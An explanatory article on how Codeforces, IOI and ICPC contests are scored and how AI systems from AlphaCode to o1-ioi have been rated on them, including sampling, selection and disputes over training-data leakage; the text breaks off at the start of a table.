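# Competitive programming ratings of AI systems, from AlphaCode to o3 and the informatics olympiad medals

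## How programming contests are scored and how Codeforces ratings work

In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and software checks the programs automatically. The busiest site for it is Codeforces, which Mike Mirzayanov and other programmers from Saratov State University in Russia launched in 2009. Codeforces holds a contest about once a week and gives each participant a public rating, a single number representing skill. There are also two prominent annual contests: the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary school students who compete alone, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three.

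Since 2022, AI developers have used these contests to report how well their systems program. They usually give an estimated Codeforces rating, calculated from simulated or past contests. The estimates rose from 1238 for DeepMind's AlphaCode in 2022 to 2724 for OpenAI's o3 and 3455 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. (OpenAI gave 2727 when it announced o3 in December 2024; 2724 comes from its February 2025 paper.) At the IOI, AI systems went from the middle of the field in 2024 to a score above every human's in 2026. Interpreting these results requires knowing what the contests reward and how a finishing place is converted into a rating.

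### A problem and its tests

A contest problem has a statement, a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, limits on running time and memory, and a set of hidden tests. In a small invented example, the input is a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, each between minus one billion and one billion. The program must print the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of one or more numbers within two seconds. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 5, from the stretch 4, −1, 2.

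The obvious program tries every stretch. A list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion stretches, far too many to check in two seconds, so this program passes the examples but fails the large hidden tests. A better program goes through the list once and computes the best sum of a stretch ending at each position. That sum is either the current number alone or the current number plus the best sum from the position before, whichever is larger. In the example, these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, so the answer is 5. Problem setters also write hidden tests to catch small mistakes in the better program. If the running maximum starts at zero, the program prints 0 for a list of only negative numbers. If the sums are stored in 32-bit integers, they overflow on a long list of large numbers.

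Under Mirzayanov's formal rules for Codeforces, the site's testing software runs a program on one test after another. The program passes a test if it ends normally, stays within the time and memory limits and prints a correct answer. It solves the problem only if it passes every test. No human has to grade the program, which is a large part of why people use these contests to measure AI systems.

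### A Codeforces round

Codeforces sorts its contests, called rounds, into divisions by difficulty. Division 1 is the hardest and is open to contestants rated 1900 and above. Division 2 rounds count toward the ratings of contestants below 2100, Division 3 rounds for those below 1600, and Division 4 rounds for those below 1400. Because these ranges overlap, contestants near a boundary can choose between divisions.

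In Divisions 1 and 2 each problem has a starting value, and the value falls while the contest runs. The user djm03178, in a 2024 guide to the scoring system, gives the current formula. A contestant who solves a problem of starting value $x$ in minute $t$ of a contest lasting $d$ minutes, after $w$ failed submissions, receives

$$\max\left(0.3x,\;\; x-\left\lfloor\frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d}\right\rfloor-50w\right).$$

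In a two-hour round, a 1000-point problem therefore loses 4 points a minute. Someone who solves it after half an hour and two failed attempts gets 1000 − 120 − 100 = 780 points. Someone who solves it at the first attempt in the last minute gets 524, and a correct solution always earns at least 300. Programs that do not compile or that fail the first test carry no penalty.

During the round, the judge runs each submission on only some of the tests, called pretests. A contestant who passes them can lock the problem, read the programs of others in the same virtual room and try to "hack" them by supplying an input on which they fail. A successful hack earns 100 points, and an unsuccessful one loses 50. After the round, the judge runs the programs that passed the pretests and were not hacked on the full set of tests, and those that fail receive no points.

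Division 3, Division 4 and Educational rounds use a simpler scheme taken from the ICPC. The contestant who solves more problems places higher, and ties go to the one with the lower penalty. The penalty is the total, over all solved problems, of the minute of the correct submission plus ten minutes for each earlier failed submission to that problem.

Points affect a Codeforces rating only through the order of finish. Time and failed attempts help decide that order, and *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem this creates for rating AI systems. A person submits programs one at a time, but a model may produce ten at once, so whoever simulates the contest has to choose the order in which they were submitted. Failed programs count against the model only if they come before the correct one.

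### From a finishing place to a rating

Codeforces ratings extend the Elo system, familiar from chess, to contests with thousands of entrants. Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, published the method. Its core is the chance that contestant A, with rating $R_A$, places above contestant B, with rating $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ above } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A contestant's chance of finishing ahead of another depends only on the difference between their ratings. It is one half when the ratings are equal, about 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91, or odds of ten to one, with a lead of 400. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The formula is an assumption about how contests turn out. The Codeforces user WasylF compared it with the results of rounds 200 to 350, separately for the two divisions, and thought the fit looked good.

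From these chances follows the place that a contestant should expect. One adds up, over all opponents, the chance that the opponent places higher, and then adds one, since a contestant whom nobody beats is first and not zeroth:

$$\text{expected rank of } A = 1+\sum_{j\neq A}\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_A-R_j)/400}}.$$

Mirzayanov's example is a Division 1 round from 2015. Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as "tourist", entered with a rating of 3503 and an expected rank of about 1.7. Petr Mitrichev, rated 3029, had an expected rank of about 10.7.

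Solving the equation in reverse gives a performance rating, which is the rating at which a contestant's actual place would have been the expected one. Suppose a newcomer finishes second against five opponents rated 2400, 2100, 1800, 1500 and 1200. No simple formula gives the newcomer's performance rating, but the expected rank always improves as the rating rises, so one can guess a rating, compute the expected rank, and adjust the guess up or down. The table gives each opponent's chance of beating the newcomer under four guesses.

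| Opponent's rating | Guess 1800 | Guess 2100 | Guess 2300 | Guess 2280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 0.969 | 0.849 | 0.640 | 0.666 |
| 2100 | 0.849 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| 1800 | 0.500 | 0.151 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 1500 | 0.151 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 1200 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| **Expected rank** | **3.50** | **2.54** | **1.95** | **2.00** |

The newcomer's performance rating is about 2280. This estimate depends almost entirely on the results against the two strongest opponents, because a newcomer with any plausible rating would almost certainly beat the player rated 1200.

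The calculation has a weakness at the top of the standings. Third place in the same field would have given about 1950, so a single place is worth more than 300 points there. In a real round with thousands of contestants, one place in the middle of the standings hardly matters, but near the top the estimate again depends on only a few opponents. First place has no finite performance rating, because the opponents' chances of finishing ahead would have to add up to zero, and under the formula they never do. This mattered little while AI systems finished in the middle of the field, but it became a practical problem once they began to win.

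Codeforces updates a contestant's rating by taking the geometric mean of the expected and actual ranks, finding the rating that fits this mean, and moving the contestant's rating halfway towards it. The new rating is therefore not the performance rating itself. If the second-placed contestant above had entered with an established rating of 1800, the expected rank would have been 3.5 and its geometric mean with second place about 2.65. The rating that fits 2.65 is about 2065, so the new rating would be around 1930. One excellent round thus raises the rating by about 130 points, and reaching 2280 takes a series of them. Developers can avoid this gradual rise by estimating an AI system's rating from performance ratings, but the variants of the performance rating in use can give quite different results.

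After each round, Codeforces shifts all the rating changes so that they add up to roughly zero, and it applies a small extra correction, of at most about ten points, to stop the top ratings from drifting upward. A new account shows a rating of 0, although the formulas treat it as 1400, as Mirzayanov explained when introducing this rule. After its first round, the account shows 500 plus whatever it gained. The displayed rating of an account with only a few rounds is therefore a poor guide to skill, whether a person or an AI system uses it.

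Since the changes nearly cancel out, a rating measures a contestant's standing relative to other contestants, not against a fixed standard. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of how programmers practise with AI, makes the same point. It adds that Codeforces is open to all and unproctored, with no enforced limit on AI assistance, while the IOI and the ICPC finals ban AI and supervise contestants in person. If many Codeforces contestants now get help from a model, a rating of 2000 may reflect somewhat stronger performance in 2026 than it did in 2021. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it is a reason to be careful with small differences between years.

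### Problem ratings and titles

Codeforces also rates its problems, on the same scale as its contestants. When the site introduced the feature, Mirzayanov defined a problem's rating as the contestant rating that gives an even chance of solving the problem during a typical round. The problem is like an opponent with that rating, so a contestant rated 200 points higher has about a 0.75 chance of solving it, and one rated 400 points higher has about a 0.9 chance.

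*Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, a proposal from the site's users that preceded the official feature, calculated a problem's rating from the standings. It used the rating of an imaginary contestant whose expected rank equals the number of people who solved the problem. In the field of five above, the same arithmetic as before gives a rating of 2280 to a problem that two contestants solved.

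Problem ratings are approximate. The site rounds them to the nearest hundred, and when Mirzayanov (2020) changed the formulas to fit expectations better, he still asked users to report ratings that were obviously wrong. A user replying to the original announcement had given an example from a regional contest, saying that a problem was rated 2500 mainly because few teams read its long statement, and that its true difficulty was nearer 1500. The ratings are also based on how often people solved a problem in about two hours while they had other problems to work on. An AI system that works on all the problems in parallel faces different time constraints, so even if it has a 50% chance of solving individual 2500-rated problems, it may not place like a 2500-rated human in a contest.

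Codeforces gives contestants titles based on their rating. The last column below applies the formula to a contestant at the bottom of each rating band attempting a problem rated 2000.

| Title | Rating from | Chance of solving a 2000-rated problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 1200 | 1% |
| Specialist | 1400 | 3% |
| Expert | 1600 | 9% |
| Candidate Master | 1900 | 36% |
| Master | 2100 | 64% |
| International Master | 2300 | 85% |
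| Grandmaster | 2400 | 91% |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 | 97% |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 | 99.7% |

Codeforces calls anyone rated below 1200 a Newbie. Korotkevich passed 4000 in August 2024, and Mirzayanov announced that he was the first person ever to do so. The highest human ratings are therefore about 4000, and very few people have ever come near that.

### The olympiad and the collegiate finals

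The IOI and the ICPC each rank their competitors once a year and award medals, not ratings. Only the IOI gives partial credit for incomplete solutions.

The IOI admits school students no older than twenty. Under its 2025 contest rules, they compete on two days, with five hours to solve three problems each day. Every problem is worth 100 points, for a total of 600. The organisers split each problem into subtasks, each worth some of the points, often by limiting the size of the input. In the invented problem above, a subtask might restrict the list to 1,000 numbers. The slow program would then earn that subtask's points, whereas on Codeforces it would earn nothing.

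A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, so one failed test usually forfeits the subtask. But the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the rules, one submission gets 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, another gets 0 and 40, and the contestant receives 70. The score does not depend on how quickly the contestant submits or how many attempts fail. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and after each one the grading system shows the score on every subtask and, where a subtask is incomplete, what went wrong on one of its tests. Each submission can therefore also provide information about the hidden tests. Human contestants are less able to exploit this than a machine is, because they have to write every program by hand within five hours.

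*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) explains that about one contestant in twelve receives gold, the next sixth of the field silver and the next quarter bronze. The gold threshold, the lowest score that earns gold, depends on how hard the year's problems were. It was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a raw score means little without the threshold for its year.

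At the ICPC World Finals, each team of three shares one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and a team got credit for a problem only when its program passed all the hidden tests. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with less penalty time. Each solved problem adds the minutes elapsed before the correct submission, plus 20 for every failed submission on that problem before it. A team that solves a problem in minute 50 on the third attempt adds 50 + 40 = 90 minutes. The top four teams take gold, the next four silver and the next four bronze.

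### Samples and submissions

Results for AI systems also require distinguishing samples from submissions. A sample is a candidate program that a model generates, and a submission is a program that is sent to the judge and counts toward the contest's submission limit or penalty. Humans submit nearly all the candidate programs they write, but a model can generate thousands of samples for a problem and submit only a handful.

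Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples solves a problem. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its samples has a pass@1 of 0.02, a pass@10 of about 0.18 and a pass@100 of about 0.87. It would achieve that last rate in a contest only if it could submit all hundred samples without penalty or identify a correct one. In practice, it needs a selection strategy to pick the few samples it submits, such as running the candidates on the examples in the problem statement or grouping those that behave alike.

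The system of Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA shows how much a score can depend on the number of samples and the way submissions are chosen. For each IOI problem, it generates up to 200 samples, submits 10 of them, and feeds the subtask scores back to the model. It repeats this cycle five times, using the same 50 submissions that a human contestant gets. On the 2025 problems, their smaller model scored 291 points with one sample per problem and 468 with the full cycle of selection and feedback. The same model scored 461 when the best result among 200 samples counted for every subtask, though this would not have been allowed in the contest because it assumes 200 submissions per problem. Only the 461 and 468 are above the gold threshold.

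### Break or steepening

The ratings and medals of AI systems have risen fast, and the rise may reflect a break or a steepening in the trend. A break is a one-time rise well above what the earlier trend predicts, after which gains return to their old yearly rate. A steepening is a lasting increase in the yearly rate. The two look alike on the day a surprising score comes out.

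## AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 reach the middle of the field and then the 85th percentile

Distinguishing a break in a trend from a steepening requires an earlier trend for comparison, and in contest programming that trend starts close to zero. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. The language models they tested, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, solved none of the 1,000 competition-level problems in the test set, which are about as hard as those at the IOI and in collegiate contests. The best of the three, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems.

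OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, followed in July 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems with one sample each. It solved 3.23% when a problem counted as solved if any of 1,000 samples was correct. OpenAI also ran the samples on the example tests in the problem statement and submitted only one that passed, and Codex then solved 3.04%. This filtering kept almost all of the gain from drawing 1,000 samples, and AlphaCode later used the same idea on a much larger scale.

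Even these low percentages are probably too high, because APPS has only a few tests for some problems. GPT-Neo appeared to solve 12 problems that had two tests each, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 programs were wrong. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) read one accepted program from their own model for each of 50 APPS problems and judged 60% of the programs incorrect.

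### From a problem statement to ten submissions

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. For each problem, the system generated up to a million samples and submitted at most ten, a limit that OpenAI later reused when it rated o3.

The developers first trained transformer models, the largest with 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in twelve programming languages. They then fine-tuned the models on CodeContests, a collection of 13,328 training problems with both correct and incorrect human submissions. Every problem in the validation and test sets appeared online after all of the training data. With 1,000 samples and ten submissions per problem, a one-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of the validation problems if it had been trained on the GitHub code first, and 4.5% if it had not.

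During fine-tuning, each problem statement carried a header with a difficulty rating, topic tags, the programming language and a note on whether the solution that followed was correct. In a contest, the developers always wrote "correct solution" in the header. Li and colleagues also changed the training objective, because ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every human solution of a problem, but a contestant needs only one program that works. Their method, GOLD, lets the model concentrate on solutions it already gives a high probability.

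To vary its samples, the system wrote half in Python and half in C++ and put random tags and difficulty ratings in the headers. The tags changed what the model wrote. On one problem about prime numbers, "brute force" tended to produce programs that searched for the answer in a loop, while "number theory" more often produced a direct formula. Out of 2,048 samples, 29 were correct with "number theory" and 9 with "brute force".

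The system then ran every sample on the example tests and threw out the roughly 99% that failed. No sample passed for about one problem in ten, but for many others thousands or tens of thousands of programs remained, far more than the ten allowed submissions.

To choose among the survivors, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to generate more test inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs for these inputs, but the system could still run the surviving programs on them and group those that printed the same results. In the earlier problem of finding the largest sum of an unbroken stretch, a correct program, a program whose running maximum wrongly starts at zero, and a slow program that tries every stretch would all print 5 on the example. On a generated input with only negative numbers, the faulty program would print 0 and the other two would print the largest number in the list, so the system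 would put the faulty program in a different group. The slow program would stay with the correct one unless a generated input was big enough to reveal its slowness.

The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Correct programs often form a large group because they tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways. The table shows how the best version did on the validation problems with ten submissions per problem.

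| Samples per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

Multiplying the number of samples by ten raised the solve rate by about five percentage points at first and by 2.4 at the end. The measured solve rates are too high because CodeContests lacks many of the long tests that catch slow programs. Li and colleagues inspected one program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved, and 46% of the programs were wrong or too slow. Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) independently found the same weakness in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*. They ran 22 C++ programs that DeepMind had published as correct solutions on inputs of the maximum size, and eight failed to finish within five seconds.

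Most of the criticism concerned AlphaCode's reliance on sampling. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) accepted that the system was an astonishing achievement but also saw in it a good deal of "monkeys typing Hamlet". He argued that if the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the program, and a 20-line program takes a million, then a 200-line program might take $10^{60}$. He also estimated that without example tests to filter on, the success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared such complaints to grumbling about the grammar of a talking dog, though he later updated the post with a colleague's version of the same exponential argument.

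### Ten contests in December 2021

Solve rates on a dataset do not show how a system would place against people, so DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's participation in real Codeforces contests, with the site's permission (DeepMind, 2022). It used all ten contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. DeepMind submitted the programs after each contest had ended, and Codeforces checked them with its own tests, which makes the contest results more reliable than the dataset figures.

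Since the system did not compete live, Li and colleagues had to decide when each submission would have arrived. They assumed that 7,500 of Google's TPU chips would generate samples throughout a two-hour contest. The system would make its first submission for a problem after 12 minutes, reach its fifth after an hour, and use the rest after 108 minutes, but it could submit earlier if enough samples had already passed the example tests. The simulation added two minutes each time for grouping the programs.

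On average, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3%, meaning 54.3% of participants did better. The figure would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the largest possible penalty. Where the result falls in this range depends on the speed of the hardware, so a developer with far fewer chips would have ended up closer to 77.2%.

Time mattered this much because the system solved so few problems. In contest 1608 it solved only one, rated 800, two minutes after the start, which placed it in the top 46.3%. Submitting the same solution at the last moment would have placed it in the top 95.7%. Over the ten contests, the first of the developers' three runs solved 15 problems within the ten-submission limit. Thirteen were rated 1200 or less, and the other two were rated 1300 and 1700. The paper also mentions a solved problem rated 1800, but the system solved it in a run without the limit,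 after 91 incorrect submissions.

The bounds leave out other sources of error. AlphaCode's average rankings in the three runs were in the top 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. The second and third runs reused the samples from the first and changed only their order, the test inputs used to group them and the choice within groups, so fresh samples would probably have produced a wider spread. Average rankings in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%.

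AlphaCode also had one advantage over a live contestant. Some problems accept several correct outputs, so a filter that required a match with the printed example would discard good programs. The developers replaced such examples with the output that most human solutions gave, which nobody could have known during the contest. Li and colleagues call the advantage slight, but the change affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run.

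To estimate a rating, the AlphaCode team reproduced the Codeforces formulas and followed an imaginary account through the ten contests in order. They did this separately for each run, and the final ratings averaged 1238. For human participants, the team's formulas gave results within 15 points of the real ratings. That margin reflects only the accuracy of the calculation, and the uncertainty about AlphaCode's skill is much larger. The team converted only the middle estimate of its places into a rating and gave no range in points. On the day of the announcement, a Codeforces post by Una_Shem put the rating at "about 1300", a looser figure that people sometimes repeat.

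The solve rates by difficulty allow a rough check on the estimated rating of 1238. With 100,000 samples, the largest model solved 69.5% of the test problems rated 800 to 1100 and 35.4% of those rated 1200 to 1500. Interpolating between the two groups gives a 50% solve rate at a problem rating of about 1200, close to the estimate, even though this test had no contest clock and accepted some programs that were too slow. By the Codeforces formula, a person rated 1238 should solve about 84% of problems rated 950, the midpoint of the easier group. AlphaCode did worse than that on easy problems, so it had to make up for it elsewhere, partly through speed.

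### Top 54% and top 28%

The paper also reports that AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. That sounds much better than the 54.3% figure, but the two count different groups. The 54.3% is an average over the participants in each of the ten contests, while the 28% counts every recently active user once, however rarely they compete.

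Li and colleagues suggest that stronger contestants compete more often, which would reconcile the two figures. A threefold difference in activity would be enough. If 28 of every 100 active users are better than AlphaCode and enter three times as many contests as the other 72, the stronger group would make 84 entries for every 72 from the weaker group, and 84 out of 156 is 54%.

Codeforces displays artificially low ratings for new accounts, which may explain part of the gap. If the 28% figure is based on displayed ratings, many newcomers counted as weaker than AlphaCode only because they had just joined. The 54.3% figure is the better guide to how the system did in a contest. Neither figure compares it with programmers in general, since people who enter Codeforces rounds are a self-selected group. Davis pointed out that a headline calling AlphaCode as good as an average human programmer went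 beyond anything DeepMind had claimed.

### How large a step AlphaCode was

The improvement from Codex to AlphaCode can't be reliably measured in rating points, because the Codex results are shares of problems solved, not contest rankings. The most direct comparison is on APPS. With five programs selected from 1,000 samples, Codex solved 3.08% of the competition-level problems. A one-billion-parameter AlphaCode model solved 4.58% under the same limits and 7.75% with 50,000 samples. It had the advantage of fine-tuning on APPS, but it was much smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Codex and lacked several parts of the full AlphaCode system, including the grouping of programs.

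Codex solved 24.5% of the introductory problems, against 20.4% for AlphaCode at 50,000 samples. This matters for the rating because AlphaCode earned its contest places mostly by solving easy problems quickly. With the same filter and hardware, Codex might also have finished ahead of a fair number of participants. A large part of the progress from solving 0.02% of competition problems to placing in the middle of the field came from drawing many more samples and choosing well among them.

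Tests in which Li and colleagues added one component at a time support the same conclusion. A one-billion-parameter model with plain fine-tuning solved 6.7% of the validation problems when it chose ten submissions from 1,000 samples, and 19.6% when it chose them from a million. Adding the training improvements and grouping raised this to 28.4%, and the largest model reached 34.2%. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from drawing more samples. AlphaCode was a clear advance on earlier systems and probably the first to compete with human contestants, but most of its parts were extensions of known methods.

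### AlphaCode 2

AlphaCode 2 followed 22 months later, in December 2023. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the team replaced the original's purpose-built models with Gemini Pro, one of Google's general language models at the time. They fine-tuned it on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, then briefly on a smaller, higher-quality set. They varied the training settings to produce a family of models and divided the samples evenly among them to get more varied programs.

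AlphaCode 2 kept AlphaCode's overall procedure, generating up to a million samples per problem and submitting at most ten. All the samples were now in C++, because the team had found its C++ programs better than its Python ones. The example tests removed about 95% of the samples, compared with 99% for AlphaCode, and left an average of 50,000 per problem. The system grouped these by behaviour and kept the ten largest groups. The main addition was a scoring model, a second fine-tuned copy of Gemini Pro that estimated how likely each program was to be correct. AlphaCode 2 submitted the highest-scoring program from each group.

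Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 past contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. It solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants on average, up from 46% for the original. (A graph in the report shows 87% for AlphaCode 2.) In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 did better than 99.5% of participants.

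The two systems' percentiles come from different calculations. Li and colleagues found AlphaCode's place in each contest and averaged the places. For AlphaCode 2, the team divided each score by the best human score in that contest, averaged the results over the 12 contests, and found the human percentile with the same average. Under the second method, one excellent contest can raise the average score, and therefore the percentile, considerably. However, the AlphaCode 2 report plots both systems on the same curve, so its own comparison between them uses one method.

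AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode had achieved with a million. Davis had worried about exponential growth, but his extrapolation held the quality of the model fixed, and a better model reduced the number of samples needed ten-thousandfold in less than two years. The team wrote that the system still needed a lot of trial and error and was too costly to run at scale.

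### Where the figure of 1650 comes from

Google DeepMind did not publish a rating for AlphaCode 2. Its report says only that the system ranks between Expert and Candidate Master, which start at 1600 and 1900. The widely repeated figure of about 1650 comes from Horace He (2023), who posts on Codeforces as Chilli and did not work on the project.

The AlphaCode 2 team had submitted its programs through ordinary Codeforces accounts, whose names followed a recognisable pattern. Horace He identified the accounts, selected one complete test run from October 2023, and noted which problems it had solved and after how many failed attempts. He added simulated time penalties to get a score for each contest, then used the public standings to find what rating a human with that score would have. In one contest, three solved problems and a penalty of 118 corresponded to a rating of 1104. The average over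 11 of the 12 contests was 1630, which the post rounds to about 1650. The reconstructed run solved 43% of the problems, the same share as in the official report, so it was very likely the officially reported run or one much like it.

The estimate is still rough. In one round, the system's result corresponded to a rating of 2196, but contestants rated as low as 1640 solved the same problems and placed lower only because they were slower. A commenter under the post suggested using the median contest instead of the mean, which would have changed the estimate by nearly 150 points, to about 1778.

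Horace He also questioned the choice of contests. Eleven of the 12 were Division 2 rounds, which do not count toward the ratings of the strongest contestants, so beating 85% of participants there is easier than in a field that included everyone. The contests were not consecutive, and the latest was from June, several months before the tests. Partway through one contest, the organisers announced that the results would not count for ratings, and many participants probably stopped trying.

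The reconstruction puts AlphaCode 2 about 400 points above AlphaCode, but part of that difference may come from the method. AlphaCode's 1238 is the rating an account would have had after ten successive updates, while AlphaCode 2's 1630 is an average of separate contest performances. The two numbers are good enough to mark the start of a trend, though the difference between them is uncertain by at least roughly a hundred points.

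### The problem rated 3200

AlphaCode 2 solved a problem rated 3200, which looked out of place among its other successes. Only 21 people had solved it during the contest, and Google featured it in a demonstration video. By the Codeforces formula, a contestant rated 1650 would have about one chance in 7,500 of solving it. The next hardest problems the system solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700, and the rest were rated 1600 or below. It also failed, after many attempts, on a problem rated 1200, which a human rated 1650 would solve about 93% of the time.

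Codeforces users soon noticed that the winning program resembled the official solution, which had been online for months. Some pointed to the same loop structure, others to the variable names, and several concluded that the solution must have been in the training data. Horace He also worried about leakage, but accepted the results as reported for the estimate.

Rémi Leblond, who led the project, replied publicly that the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest, and that searches of the pre-training data had not turned up the problem, its solutions or the official explanation. Gemini could not solve the problem before fine-tuning. Even after it, the share of correct samples was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems from the training set. Leblond explained that the submitted programs looked alike because they all came from one small group that had passed the filter. Another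 member of the team added that the system solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on, compared with 43% on the test contests.

These answers are reasonable. The low share of correct samples is the most persuasive, since a memorised solution should come up often. The problem also has a short solution, so independent programs could easily look similar. But outsiders had no access to the training data and could not repeat the searches. Many users asked for a test in live contests, where no solution exists online beforehand.

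The dispute affects the rating less than the attention it received would suggest, because the problem belonged to one of the eleven equally weighted contests in the average. Even if excluding the problem lowered the system's performance in that contest by 1,000 points, the estimate would fall by about 90 points, to roughly 1540.

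## From GPT-4o to o1, and a specialised version at the 2024 olympiad

AlphaCode 2 chose its ten submissions from up to a million samples per problem. Most people who used AI for programming at the time got a single answer from a general chat model, and those answers were poor by contest standards. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it estimated the model's Codeforces rating at 392, below the 5th percentile. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a rating of 808, the 11th percentile, for GPT-4o, the company's main chat model that year. Both ratings are far below AlphaCode's 2022 rating of 1238.

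The chat models did worse mainly because nobody drew huge numbers of samples from them and picked the best. AlphaCode 2 used this method with a fine-tuned general language model from the same year and reached a rating of about 1650.

GPT-4's figure is also low because of how OpenAI calculated it. The company simulated ten contests a hundred times each, with ten attempts per problem. For each simulated contest, it repeated the rating update until the rating stopped changing, then averaged the results. In about half of the simulations GPT-4 solved nothing, which counted as a rating of 0. The other half must therefore have averaged nearly 800, and in its best contest the model reached about 1300. An average with so many zeros is hard to compare with other ratings, so GPT-4o probably improved on GPT-4 by less than the rise from 392 to 808.

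A test in live rounds gave a similar result. One Codeforces user entered unedited GPT programs in nine rated rounds, using GPT-4's predecessors in the first three. The account's rating peaked at 797. For each problem, the user reported errors back to the model and asked for four or five retries. Six programs solved their problems. Nine others passed the first tests but turned out to be too slow, like the program in the earlier example that tries every stretch.

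A contestant rated 808 has a roughly even chance of solving the easiest Codeforces problems, which are rated 800, and about a one in ten chance of solving a problem rated 1200.

### What o1 did differently

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and published results for a stronger model, o1, that was not yet available. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Contest problems suit this well because software can check the attempts.

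According to OpenAI, the training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one fails. For example, when asked for a program that finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, a chat model usually starts writing code almost at once. A reasoning model can first consider trying every run of numbers, work out that this would be too slow, and find the faster method. It can then check that method by working through a list of negative numbers. AlphaCode could also try many approaches, but only in separate samples, so it could not use the errors in one sample to improve another.

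The longer chain of thought takes more computation for each answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. Its charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the computation. They show results on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and not on programming.

o1 could also run code. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's later paper on its contest results, explains that the company trained o1 to write and execute programs in a secure environment. The model can check whether a program compiles and passes the example tests, and then revise it, all within one sample. The same paper mentions that o1-preview had no training in executing code. The rise from GPT-4o to o1-preview therefore came from reasoning in text, while the ability to run programs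 may explain part of the further rise to o1. OpenAI has not measured the two effects separately.

In simulated contests with up to ten submissions per problem, o1-preview had an estimated rating of 1258 and o1 had an estimated rating of 1673. o1-preview's rating is close to AlphaCode's, and o1's is close to the estimate for AlphaCode 2. Because o1 did this without a selection strategy designed for programming contests, it is a bigger advance than the similar ratings suggest. o1's rating was 865 points higher than GPT-4o's, which corresponds to odds of about 145 to one that o1 would place higher in a contest.

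OpenAI put o1-preview in the 62nd percentile of human competitors, but DeepMind had placed AlphaCode, rated 20 points lower, ahead of 72% of recently active users. Either the two companies counted different groups or Codeforces's user base had changed, so the ratings are the safer basis for comparing these systems.

Contestants could not test o1 in September, but they could use o1-mini, a smaller model with a reported rating of 1650. A commenter on a post by the Codeforces user sberens reported giving o1-mini five problems rated 1600, of which it solved three at the first attempt in C++. The Codeforces formula gives a contestant rated 1650 a 57% chance of solving such a problem, so the result is consistent with the reported rating. However, five problems is a very small sample, and the tester could not rule out that the model had seen the published solutions. Another commenter, who sets problems,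 found that o1-mini failed on the third problem of a Division 2 round and on a co-author's second problem, but still thought OpenAI's figure was about right or slightly too high.

### Three ratings for o1-ioi

OpenAI also built o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The team continued o1's reinforcement learning with a focus on difficult programming problems. The extra training improved the model's C++ and its use of test runs, and taught it the olympiad's submission format.

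*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives three Codeforces ratings for o1-ioi: one without selection, one with a filter that rejects any program that fails the public tests, and one with the full selection strategy. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the Codeforces formula to each rating.

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile | Chance of solving a 2000-rated problem |
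|---|---|---|---|
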